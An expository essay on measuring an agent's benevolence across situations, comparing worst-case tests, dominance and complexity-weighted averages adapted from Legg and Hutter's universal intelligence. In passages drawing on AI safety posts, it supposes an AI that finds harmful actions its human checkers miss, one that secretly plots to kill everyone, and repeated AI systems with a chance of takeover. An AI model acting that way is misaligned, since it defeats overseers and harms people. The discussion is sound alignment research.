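# Judging an agent benevolent across all situations: worst-case and weighted measures

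## From acting well in one situation to being a benevolent agent

A benevolent agent is, roughly, one that acts for the good of others. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and responds with actions, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. People call both acts and agents benevolent, but an agent that acts benevolently in one situation may not do so in another. A doctor may treat one patient with great care and neglect the next. A program may help everyone who tries it during testing and then harm a user who writes to it in another language. Even an evaluator who can tell how benevolently an agent acts in any one situation still has to combine those judgments into a verdict on the agent. The evaluator could require benevolence in every situation, take an average that gives some situations more weight than others, or use a rule in between.

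The best-developed model for such a combination comes from the theory of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) scores an agent by its success across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. Nobody seems to have published a measure of quite this kind for benevolence, so the obvious candidate is the same formula with benevolence in place of reward. However, the known theorems concern reward or intelligence, and each applies to benevolence only under some condition.

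### Early definitions of a benevolent agent

Computer scientists began to write about benevolent agents in the 1980s, using the phrase in a narrow sense. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed that almost all researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of several programs solving problems together, gave the programs identical or at least non-conflicting goals. Such programs share data freely and carry out whatever tasks the others request. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it because they wanted to study agents that bargain. Ten years later it had become a standard definition. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, describe benevolence as the assumption that goals do not conflict, so that each agent tries to carry out any request it receives.

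Benevolence cannot just mean granting every request, because an agent that did so would also help a burglar. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, reviewed the early definitions and offered a wider one with four conditions. The agent must help voluntarily, without a command. It must intend the action to benefit its society and expect no immediate reward. It must also be pursuing a goal of its own, which the helpful act neither blocks nor advances. Their running example is a mattress in the road. A driver who stops to drag it away gets nothing in return and loses more time than one who steers around it, but everyone behind benefits. If a passenger is having a heart attack, the driver should leave the mattress there.

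How much good the helpful act does also depends on the situation. In the technical report *Benevolent Agents*, Mohamed and Huhns (1998) simulated agents that carry boxes across a grid to a drop zone. The benevolent agents move obstructing boxes out of the way for others, while the rest walk around the boxes. In one layout, the non-benevolent agents never reached the drop zone. In another, the benevolent agents needed about 435 moves on average over three runs, against 577 for the others. With 21 boxes and three agents, however, benevolence seemed slightly less efficient, at 245 moves against 219. Three runs per layout is weak evidence, and the number of moves measures efficiency more than anyone's good. Still, putting a single figure on the value of the benevolent policy would require deciding how much each layout counts.

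Yudkowsky (2001), in the book-length design study *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, considered the question for machines that might far exceed human abilities. He used "Friendly" to describe actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, whether or not the machine shares the human instinct for friendship. He noticed that futurists disagreed about Friendly behaviour partly because they pictured different situations. One imagined a program running a city's traffic lights, while another imagined a superintelligence managing all the matter in a solar system. Yudkowsky answered that a perfectly Friendly AI does the perfectly Friendly thing in whatever role it is given. The right act also depends on the facts. If two factions on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on, the Friendly traffic controller picks the side that actually produces fewer accidents. Nobody could write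 out such conditionals in advance for every case, and Yudkowsky required that the design not depend on anyone doing so.

A further reason to look across many situations appears in a short encyclopedia article by JoshuaFox (2012), in *Benevolence*. An agent may help others because it values their welfare, or because helping pays. The article argues that for an artificial general intelligence helping pays only while humans are roughly its equals in power. Two agents with these different reasons could match each other act for act in every situation of equal power and part ways in the others. (Whether benevolence consists in the disposition behind the acts is a separate question.)

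### Policies, environments and situations

Legg and Hutter use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. The environment produces an observation, the agent responds with an action from a finite list, and the cycle repeats. The history is the record of observations and actions so far. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. The model represents the agent only by its policy and leaves out the agent's inner workings. An environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation for every history.

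Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they land the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins the coins. The three guesses are the actions, and the fallen coins are the observation. With fair coins, the policy of always guessing 1 wins half the time, and no policy does better. With two double-headed coins, it never wins. A policy that counts the heads and adjusts its guesses does fairly well with either pair.

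In this model a reward accompanies each observation, and an agent's value in an environment is the expected total of its rewards. Benevolence does not quite fit this model, because what happens to the people an agent affects is not a signal the agent receives, and it may never find out. An older formulation, from *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), fits better. It describes an environment by its underlying states, of which the agent perceives only a filtered part, and values a policy by applying a utility function to the whole history of states. The utility function lies outside the agent, which need not represent or pursue it. For benevolence, then, the environment $\mu$ has to determine what happens to everyone concerned, whether or not the agent observes it. The situation score $b(\pi,\mu)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how benevolently policy $\pi$ acts in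 environment $\mu$.

A situation here is an environment that the agent meets from its first step, so it is more like a doctor's whole posting on a ward than a single prescription. The score therefore has to summarise a stretch of time, and Legg and Hutter show that the length of that stretch can change which agent scores higher. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, and after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. If each round were a patient, many people would refuse to accept poor results for the first 80 in exchange for the later successes. Legg and Hutter deal with timing by requiring that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1, so that each environment includes its own trade-off between early and late reward. Whoever defines $b$ has to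 settle the same trade-off before making any comparison across situations.

The score also averages over chance within an environment. If a fair coin decides whether a policy scores a perfect 1 or a terrible 0, its expected score for that situation is 0.5. An evaluator who treats heads and tails as separate situations would instead record a 1 for one and a 0 for the other.

Judging an agent requires choosing a situation score, an environment class (the set of situations that count) and an aggregation rule (the function that turns all of the agent's situation scores into one verdict or number). These choices can be made separately, as work on intelligence measures shows. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that Legg and Hutter's definition still yields a measure when the environment class is narrower than theirs. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*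 (2023) treats their measure as one of a family that allows any nonnegative weights on the values, which in that paper run from −1 to 1. Russell and Subramanian had already averaged over a set of environments, using whatever probabilities the designer assigns to them.

### Program length as a source of weights

Legg and Hutter wanted the class to be as large as possible, but they could not include every environment, because most mathematically possible ones have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. They therefore kept only the computable environments, of which there are still infinitely many. These cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite, so some must count for more than others. A prior is a set of such weights, one for each situation in the class, that sum to at most 1.

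Their prior gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can produce. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, $K(\mu)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it on that machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a trillion coin flips will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips themselves. Each environment gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program the machine accepts is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. The rationale is Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

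Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely intricate environment in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so even a policy of doing nothing is optimal. Similarly, a test of benevolence could use an intricate world in which nobody's fate depends on the agent. Complexity also has no fixed relation to the stakes, since a very short program could describe a world in which one wrong action kills everybody.

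No algorithm computes $K$ exactly, so a test can only approximate it. $K$ also depends on the reference machine, but switching machines can lengthen a shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one. Legg and Hutter call this constant small for reasonable machines, but even a ten-bit shift changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

### What the situation score may measure

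Any score presupposes some standard of what is good for people. In *'Beneficial'*, Yudkowsky reserves that word for whatever the speaker means by "really actually good", with no mistakes in the evaluation, and applies it to events, agents and policies. Even after the evaluator has specified such a standard, several quite different scores remain possible.

A welfare score measures how well off people end up, but benefit can also be defined by a person's freedoms, as *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) does. In that paper, an interaction improves a set of options if, for every option in the old set, the new set contains one the person values at least as much. The paper counts a gain in freedoms alone as weakly beneficial, since the new options may be trivial, and reserves "meaningful" benefit for gains in basic capabilities or in the life plans a person can carry out. Taken literally, this definition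 of improvement also holds when nothing changes, because every option is at least as good as itself, so a score built on it would need a stricter clause to keep an idle agent from passing.

A welfare score unfairly penalizes agents in hopeless circumstances. In a field hospital without drugs, the best doctor alive might save only one patient in ten. A shortfall score compares the result with the best that any policy could have achieved there, so a doctor who saves one in ten gets full marks. To compute it, the evaluator has to know the best achievable result in each environment and choose between a ratio and a difference. If the best achievable welfare is 0.02 and the agent achieves 0.01, the ratio gives a score of 0.5, while subtracting the difference from 1 gives 0.99.

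"The best that any policy could have achieved" is also a harsh standard because some policies succeed by accident. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has settled on "Yes" and does not know that giving that answer again will get them shot. The best policy is to answer "No" only to the thirteenth note, which nobody could have had a reason to do. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent should take the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, even if it sometimes fails.

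An evidence score rates the benevolence of a choice by what the agent had reason to believe. A doctor who prescribes the indicated drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy therefore loses no points. This is probably the closest score to how people assign blame. But the evaluator needs a prior over the possible environments to judge what the evidence supported, so the verdict depends on that prior even if the aggregation rule uses no weights.

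The crudest option is to score an act 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The four conditions of Mohamed and Huhns work this way, since an act either meets them or does not. Such a score is easy to apply, but it gives every failure the same 0, whether the act is a brusque reply or a massacre.

### Whether scores from different situations can be compared

Scores from different situations may not be comparable, even though they all lie between 0 and 1. Economists and philosophers met this problem in combining the welfare of different people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the possible comparisons precisely. Its definitions can be applied here by replacing persons with situations and social options with policies. A level comparison is then a claim that a policy does at least as well in one situation as some policy does in another. A unit comparison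 is a claim that the gain from changing policy in one situation is, say, three times the gain from changing policy in another. A zero comparison is a claim only about whether a score is above, at or below a fixed threshold.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, note that summing people's welfare requires comparable gains and losses, while a rule that looks at whoever is worst off requires comparable levels. Likewise, averaging an agent's scores across situations requires comparable units, and taking the minimum requires comparable levels. A pass mark requires only a meaningful threshold in each situation.

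For example, policy P scores 0.5 in each of two situations, while policy Q scores 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other. Q has the higher average (0.55 against 0.5), but P has the higher minimum (0.5 against 0.2).

- If only levels are meaningful, replacing every score by its square root changes nothing real. P still has the higher minimum, but it now has the higher average as well, at 0.71 against 0.70. The ranking by average was an artefact of the scale.
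- If only units are meaningful, subtracting 0.4 from every score in the first situation changes nothing real. Q's average stays ahead by the same 0.05. The minimum of P has dropped to 0.1, though, and Q now leads on that count with 0.2.

If scores can't be compared at all across situations, little can be done to combine them into an overall ranking of policies. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, as extended by Amartya Sen, is about persons, but the mathematics also applies to any finite class of two or more situations, provided that there are at least three policies to rank and any pattern of scores could occur. Suppose a rule makes no comparisons of scores across situations, ranks all the policies consistently, puts one policy above another whenever it scores higher in every situation, and ranks any two policies by their own scores alone. Then there must be one situation where a higher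 score always puts a policy above another in the overall ranking, whatever their scores in the other situations.

Evaluators can force scores from different situations onto a common scale by setting the worst outcome in each situation to 0 and the best to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to doing the same with people, which is that it would equate the welfare of a modest eater content with cheap food and that of someone satisfied only by caviar. Applied to situations, the method would ignore differences in stakes. If the worst an agent could do in one situation was serve cold tea instead of hot, and in another let a village drown, either choice would lower its score by the same amount. Morreau and Weymark add that a number measures nothing until someone specifies its scale, just as a length of 6 means nothing without a unit. A pass mark of 0.5 therefore means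 nothing until the evaluator has fixed what 0 and 1 stand for.

Some situations contain nobody to benefit. Mohamed and Huhns remark that a benevolent entity can exist only among other entities, "never alone", which suggests excluding such situations from the class. An evaluator who includes them needs a convention for scoring them. Giving every policy a 0 there would reduce every agent's minimum to 0, while giving every policy a 1 would leave the minimum unchanged. In an average, either convention shifts all agents' scores by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The convention should depend on the environment rather than the outcome, because if any agent that ended up with nobody around received a 1, an agent could earn it by killing everyone.

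### The richness condition

Several theorems depend on how varied the environment class is. A class meets the richness condition if, for any pattern of actions, it contains environments where that pattern helps and others where it harms. Legg and Hutter's class of computable environments meets the analogous condition for reward almost automatically, since an environment may attach rewards to actions by any computable rule. For any fixed, computable policy, one environment gives reward as long as the agent's actions match that policy, and another gives reward only after the agent departs from it.

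For benevolence, the condition is a substantive assumption. The standard of what is good for people stays the same across environments, so the variety has to come from the facts. If an action is a bare symbol, such as pressing the left button, its effects depend on the environment. The left button might release medicine in one world and poison in another, though the two worlds look the same beforehand. A class that includes both worlds is rich with respect to that button. If the class instead contains only worlds where human bodies are as they actually are, stabbing a healthy person does harm in virtually all of them. The condition then fails for stabbing, though it may still hold for prescribing an untested drug.

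The choice of score matters here too. Under an evidence score, a policy that always follows the evidence does well in every environment, including the one where the button turns out to release poison. The condition therefore fails however varied the class of environments is.

Which results carry over therefore depends on the condition. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no policy beats another when all problems count equally. They require every success to be matched by an equally weighted failure somewhere in the class. The bad-prior theorems show how far an unfortunate choice of weights can distort a learner's behaviour or its score, and they require environments that punish exactly the behaviour in question. Both kinds of proof can assign rewards arbitrarily. When benevolence replaces reward, the proofs hold only to the extent that the class and the score allow the same variety.

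### Three agents in four situations

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the class contains four situations, whose shortest programs on some reference machine are 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of these programs is the beginning of another, and their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Real environments would need far longer programs. We also assume that both levels and units are comparable across the four situations, so that either a minimum or an average can be used.

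| Situation | Shortest program (bits) | Weight at one half per bit | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A is moderately benevolent in all four situations. Agent B acts perfectly except in one of the two most complex situations, where it acts as badly as possible. Agent C acts just as badly in the simplest situation and perfectly in the rest. B and C have the same four scores but in different situations, so a rule can distinguish them only if it depends on which situation each score comes from.

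## Requiring benevolence in every situation

The strictest way to combine situation scores lets no good score make up for a bad one. Under the universal test, an evaluator picks a threshold $\tau$ and passes a policy only if $b(\pi,\mu) \geq \tau$ for every environment $\mu$ in the class. The minimum uses no threshold and grades a policy by its lowest score. An infinite class may have no lowest score, in which case the grade is the largest number that no score falls below. For scores of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, that number is 0. Either way, a policy passes the universal test exactly when its grade is at least $\tau$.

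Of the three agents in the example above, A has a minimum score of 0.6, while B and C have a minimum of 0. With a threshold of 0.5, A passes and the others fail. B fails despite its three perfect scores, and gets the same grade as an agent that behaved as badly as possible in all four situations. The situation where B fails has a weight of only 1/8, but this doesn't affect the result either. Under a weighted average, that situation would need a weight of more than 0.4 for A to score higher than B.

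In return, the evaluator gets a guarantee that does not depend on any prior. A weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest score in it, so A's average is at least 0.6 whatever the weights. Two evaluators who disagree about which situations are likely can both rely on this bound.

### Why a single failure might matter so much

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguished several reasons AI safety researchers give for assuming that things will go as badly as possible. The post is about planning research, and some of these reasons are much better than others for grading an agent.

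The best reason to require benevolence in every situation is that someone may be looking for the failure. In Shlegeris's example, ten smart people check the proposed actions of an AI that is trying to do harm. The AI will probably find a harmful action that they miss, even if such actions are rare. With a benevolent agent, the person searching is more likely to be an outsider. Suppose a pharmacist gives out dangerous drugs only to people who bring a particular kind of forged letter. Hardly any customer would bring one by chance, but a dealer who hears about it will bring one every week.

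Shlegeris contrasts this with stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors. Some of the networks it could produce might be dangerous, but it does not search for them, so "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". Shlegeris admitted confusing the two arguments until just before writing the post.

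The same distinction separates the minimum from the average. If situations come from an indifferent source, the frequency of the bad ones matters, and an average can account for it. No fixed set of weights can represent an opponent, because an opponent chooses the situation based on the agent. It would confront B with situation 4 and C with situation 1. If an opponent sets the weights after studying the agent, the average equals the minimum. But real opponents have limits, so the argument supports a minimum over the situations an opponent could bring about. A drug dealer, for example, can forge a letter but can't change what the drugs do to the body. One commenter on the post similarly described the security mindset as assigning realistic probabilities while remembering that an intelligent agent may appear and raise the low ones.

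People can also find the failing case without meaning any harm. Another commenter pointed out that software users rarely want to break a program, but trying to get something out of it tends to lead them to unusual cases. If a benefits clerk approves every claim that contains a certain phrase, honest claimants will learn to use the phrase.

Repetition is a weaker reason to require benevolence in every situation. One reply to the post imagined developers who keep training new AI systems at a constant level of sophistication, each with a tiny chance of being able to take over, until one of them can. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per encounter has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million independent encounters. But an evaluator who knows those numbers can include them in an average and doesn't need to treat the rarest failure as certain.

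Some of Shlegeris's other reasons concern where to spend effort. If progress helps most in worlds where the odds of disaster are about even, someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should plan for worlds that are worse than they expect. Every item on a long list of unlikely dangers may also deserve work, since a hundred independent dangers at 1% each leave only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, suggested separating when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on worlds where they do. An engineer might work mainly on the worst situation and still judge the finished machine by its average performance.

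The remaining reason is generality. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. Similarly, an evaluator who has no idea where an agent will end up could require benevolence everywhere. Shlegeris adds the condition that the pessimistic assumptions must not make the problem impossible. The requirement fails this condition when the class of situations is rich.

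### Situations that defeat every agent

With a welfare score, a single world where nobody can help gives every agent a minimum of 0. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a "hell" environment that gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. A short program can produce it, so it belongs to the class of all computable environments, and no policy can earn a high reward in every member of that class. The counterpart for benevolence is a world where everyone suffers as much as possible regardless of what the agent does. If the class contains one such world, kind and cruel agents have the same minimum, even if the class doesn't meet the full richness condition.

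A shortfall score solves the problem in the hopeless world, but every agent still fails on this score in some other environment. The best achievable result in the hopeless world is also 0, so no agent falls short of it, and subtracting the shortfall from 1 gives every agent a perfect score (the ratio version needs a convention for 0 divided by 0).

Suppose an agent must take $k$ actions in a row, each chosen from $|A|$ possible actions. One string of actions, $s$, greatly benefits everyone, and any other string leaves everyone in permanent misery. Whatever the agent does, it sees the same blank screen until the last action. The best policy for this environment plays $s$ and gets perfect results, so the agent's shortfall score equals its chance of playing $s$.

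There is one such environment for each of the $|A|^k$ possible strings. They all look identical while the agent is choosing, so its chance $p(s)$ of playing a given string is the same in all of them. These chances sum to 1, and therefore they cannot all be greater than $1/|A|^k$. At least one string must satisfy

$$p(s) \leq |A|^{-k}.$$

In the environment that rewards this string, the agent scores at most $|A|^{-k}$. With two actions and 20 steps, that is less than one in a million. If the class contains such environments for every length $k$, every policy has a minimum score of 0, and no policy passes the universal test at any threshold above 0.

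Leike and Hutter use, for another purpose, an environment close to the one-step case, in which one first action leads to permanent reward and the other to none. If the class also contains the mirror image of this environment, no policy can have a minimum above 1/2. An agent that flips a fair coin reaches 1/2, while a deterministic agent scores 0 in one of the two environments. For strings of a fixed length, too, the agent that picks each action at random has the highest minimum. It is odd to reward random choice as benevolence, though it may be a sensible strategy against an enemy who sets the code after studying the agent.

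The argument depends on the first attempt being final. If the agent could try again, it could work through all the strings and eventually help everyone, though with a delay. The environment prevents this with a trap, a part of it that the agent cannot leave once it has entered. Such an environment need not be very unusual. For example, an antidote might sit in a safe that destroys its contents after one wrong four-digit code. An agent with no clue to the code can't guarantee better than a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, and few people would think it less benevolent for failing. An evaluator could exclude such environments from the class, but the verdict would then depend on what else the evaluator excludes.

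### Judging by the evidence

An evidence score gives full marks to any guess at the safe's code, because one guess is as reasonable as another when the agent has no clue. This makes the universal test possible to pass again, since it covers the bodies of evidence that an agent might face and no longer requires the agent to be lucky in every world.

But an evidence score depends on the evaluator's prior. Suppose that pressing the button would save one life in the world where it releases medicine and take one in the world where it releases poison. An evaluator who gives the medicine world a probability of 0.9 will fail an agent that doesn't press the button, while one who gives it a probability of 0.4 will fail an agent that does. The universal test then requires the agent to choose the best action under the evaluator's prior in every situation.

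Using the agent's own prior would be worse. An agent might believe that the crops will fail unless it sacrifices a child each spring. Given that belief, the sacrifice is the kind thing to do, so the agent would count as benevolent.

How much the hidden prior matters depends on how much the agent can find out. If the agent finds a clue that is a thousand times more likely in the medicine world, the evaluator who started at 0.9 moves to about 0.9999 and the one who started at 0.4 moves to about 0.9985, so they now agree about the button. Most evaluators may well be able to share a universal requirement that covers only choices where the evidence is overwhelming. But a rich class also contains many situations where the clues are scarce or misleading, and in those the evaluators still disagree.

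### The agent that does nothing

The evaluator could also make the test possible to pass by requiring only that the agent never leave anyone worse off than if it had stayed still. Suppose every situation in the class offers a null action, such as standing in a corner, that harms nobody. An agent that always takes this action passes in every situation without learning anything or helping anyone, even if a child is drowning nearby.

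Safety guarantees for AI raise a similar worry. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) describes a plan to accept a powerful AI's proposed policy only if it comes with an argument that the policy satisfies a formal specification. Dalrymple thinks the plan's most likely failure is paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing, but that some valuable tasks can be specified without this result. One example is a robot that installs solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and talks to people only through a highly structured script.

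Joe Collman was more doubtful in a reply to davidad. Collman accepted that pushing some simple property to an extreme might guarantee safety, but expected the resulting system to do nothing useful. Collman had the same worry about allowing a small risk, with a limit of less than one catastrophic event per thousand years, because many ways to stay under that limit could be highly undesirable.

The obvious fix is to require the agent to provide some help as well as do no harm. In davidad's sketch, the specification limits the most important bad outcomes and also secures "some baseline minimum of good things". This requirement is reasonable for a particular model of the actual world. Across a rich class of situations, it fails again in the hopeless world, where no agent can supply the baseline, and in the case of the safe, where no agent knows how to. Requiring help only when the agent has good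 reason to think it can help would excuse both failures, but the evaluator would again need a prior to decide what counts as good reason.

The assumption that the null action is harmless is a strong one. A driver at high speed can't safely let go of the wheel, and a surgeon can't safely stop halfway through an operation. Under the richness condition, standing still is a pattern of actions like any other, and the class contains worlds where it does harm, such as one where a bomb goes off unless someone presses a switch. The idle agent meets the requirement only if the evaluator has excluded those worlds.

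### Comparing agents situation by situation

The evaluator could drop absolute grades and only compare agents. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high in every situation and strictly higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy dominates it. This comparison needs neither weights nor a common scale, because it only compares scores within the same situation. It is also quite cautious about ranking agents. In the four-situation example, no agent dominates another, though A would dominate an agent that scored 0.5 in every situation.

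AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses its actions to maximise expected reward, averaging over all computable environments. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that includes all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies.

They prove by contradiction that no deterministic policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates another deterministic policy $\pi$.

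1. The rival must do strictly better than $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must therefore reach a common history there, call it $h'$, after which they choose different actions at some step $k$ and the rival does better.
2. Leike and Hutter construct a new environment that replays the observations and rewards of $h'$, whatever the agent does. Up to step $k$, both policies act alike and collect the same rewards.
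3. At step $k$, the environment checks the action. If it is the one that $\pi$ takes, the reward is 1 forever. If it is anything else, the reward is 0 forever.
4. So $\pi$ beats the rival in this environment, and the rival does not dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter multiply the reward at each step $t$ by a discount factor $\gamma_t$, so that rewards in the distant future count for less. Apart from a constant positive factor, the gap between the policies in the new environment is

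$$V_{\mu}^{\pi} - V_{\mu}^{\tilde\pi} = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty}\gamma_t > 0.$$

The sum must be positive, because the rival could not have done better from step $k$ onwards in the original environment if no later reward counted.

The constructed worlds are called "buddy environments" because each one favours $\pi$ over a particular rival. Such an environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also has only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments as well. The argument extends to policies that randomise, provided the environment rewards an action that $\pi$ is more likely to take than its rival at the first point where their action probabilities differ.

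The theorem also holds for benevolence if the class contains the necessary buddies. For a doctor who gives patients the indicated drug not to dominate an attacker who stabs them, there must be a world where stabbing helps and the drug does not. Such a world exists if bodies may work in any computable way. If the class contains only worlds with ordinary human bodies, the general proof no longer applies, but one strange case may still be enough. For example, the patient may be about to detonate a bomb that would kill a crowd, and nobody knows. On a welfare score, the attacker does better in that world, so the doctor no longer dominates. An evidence score puts the doctor ahead again, because the attacker had no reason to suspect a bomb.

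Over a rich class, the minimum therefore gives all agents the same grade, while dominance leaves every pair of agents unranked unless their scores are identical throughout.

### Trivial, impossible or sensible

Commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed about whether worst-case aims make sense. One found them attractive because they are easy to think about, since the simplest assumption about a problem is that it never comes up, and the next simplest is that it always does, in its worst form. A machine-learning researcher objected that problems in that field are usually impossible to solve under worst-case assumptions, and cited the no-free-lunch theorem.

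Dalrymple drew the opposite lesson from the theorem, arguing that worst-case problems are trivial because "a brute-force search satisfies the criterion of worst-case optimality". Someone searching a hundred boxes for a coin may find it in the last one whatever order they choose, so opening the boxes in turn is already optimal in the worst case. Dalrymple concluded that making progress requires moving on to the average case, which is harder.

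The answer was that people want an acceptable solution, and the best worst-case solution will usually be unacceptably bad. Participants then largely agreed that finding the policy with the best worst case is usually easier than finding the one with the best average, but that reaching a given standard in the worst case is harder than reaching it on average, since the lowest score can't exceed the average. The unguessable strings illustrate both points for benevolence. When every policy has a minimum of 0, all of them tie for the best minimum, but none reaches a positive threshold.

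Another commenter thought that worst-case guarantees could make sense with the right goal. A learner can guarantee low regret even in the worst case, where good predictions are impossible. Regret is the gap between the learner's performance and what the best of some set of alternatives would have achieved in the same circumstances. For example, a forecaster with ten advisers can combine their advice so that, over a long enough period, the forecasts are on average nearly as good as the best adviser's, even if an enemy picks the weather in advance. This guarantee is of little use if all ten advisers forecast badly. It also requires that one day's mistake not affect the next day's weather. In the safe example, one wrong code destroys the antidote, so later learning can't close the gap.

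The same commenter hoped that "not deliberately murder you" might be a similarly sensible goal for a robot in the worst case, and left open whether it is feasible. Because the rule covers only deliberate killing, a robot that unknowingly presses a poisoned button has not broken it, so a world with hidden poison does not make the rule impossible to keep. A narrow prohibition on flagrant harm, judged by what the agent could tell, is probably the most defensible form of the universal demand. An idle robot still passes, so the prohibition can rule agents out but cannot show that an agent is benevolent.

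### A percentage in place of a pass

A separate forum discussion about the meaning of "aligned" considered replacing the pass mark with a number. One participant used the word for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. This definition counts an AI as aligned but mistaken if it mistreats simulated minds because it has not realised that this is wrong, but excludes an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. The participant thought that no AI would ever know every relevant fact, so any usable definition had to tolerate some mistakes, and there might be no sharp line between success and failure.

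The other participant wanted to know which mistakes were too serious to tolerate, and suggested calling an AI X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible in the universe. This measure is the ratio form of a shortfall score, applied to a whole universe.

The first participant objected that the number would reflect much besides alignment. An AI might lose most of the available value because a physics experiment went wrong, or because competitors forced it to take risks. Unlimited computing power would also hide the problems that mattered most in practice, such as an AI's poor understanding of the people it serves. The proposer replied that competition and limited computing power could be described with separate terms, such as "competitively aligned" or "feasibly aligned". The first participant was willing to call the idealised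 property "asymptotically aligned", but wanted to keep "aligned" for systems as they actually run.

A third participant preferred something closer to a universal test with a low threshold: an aligned system should be able to do at least some ambitious things without causing anything terrible, and it should fail gracefully even in ways its developers had not foreseen. This is still too strong if it applies to outcomes in every possible world, because a rich class of possible worlds includes some where any ambitious act leads to catastrophe.

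The percentage avoids an all-or-nothing verdict within one universe, but it does not settle how to judge an AI that might find itself in any of several. Even unlimited computing power does not help an AI guess a code it has no information about, so its percentage will be high in some universes and close to 0 in others. If the class contains codes of every length, taking the lowest percentage would again give every AI a grade of 0. To get a more informative grade, the evaluator has to give the high percentages some weight and decide how much.

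## Averaging benevolence with weights that favour simple situations

An average lets good scores count even when one score is 0, so a single impossible situation no longer gives every agent the same grade. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as a weighted sum of this kind:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The class $E$ contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

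The formula follows an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The expected reward represents achieving goals, and the sum over $E$ represents the wide range. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is there because an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments fit what it has seen so far. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that prefer the simpler explanation to do better on average, so they gave simple environments more weight.

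Their measure gives the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because chess is just one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in any other. A crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of which actions brought reward after which observations, since almost every environment contains some regularity that it can exploit.

### Putting benevolence in place of reward

Replacing the reward by the situation score gives a weighted measure of benevolence:

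$$B(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,b(\pi,\mu)$$

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. In the four-situation example, agent B gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, agent A gets 0.6, and agent C gets 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.5. The minimum ranks A first, with B and C tied. The average ranks B first and C last, because B fails in a situation with weight 1/8 and C fails in one with weight 1/2.

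Replacing rewards with situation scores also means that the agent no longer receives the values it is judged on. Legg and Hutter mention a more accurate model in which a separate goal system interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. When benevolence is measured, the evaluator interprets the situation but sends the agent nothing. A shopkeeper who is honest only to keep customers therefore gets full marks in every situation where honesty keeps them.

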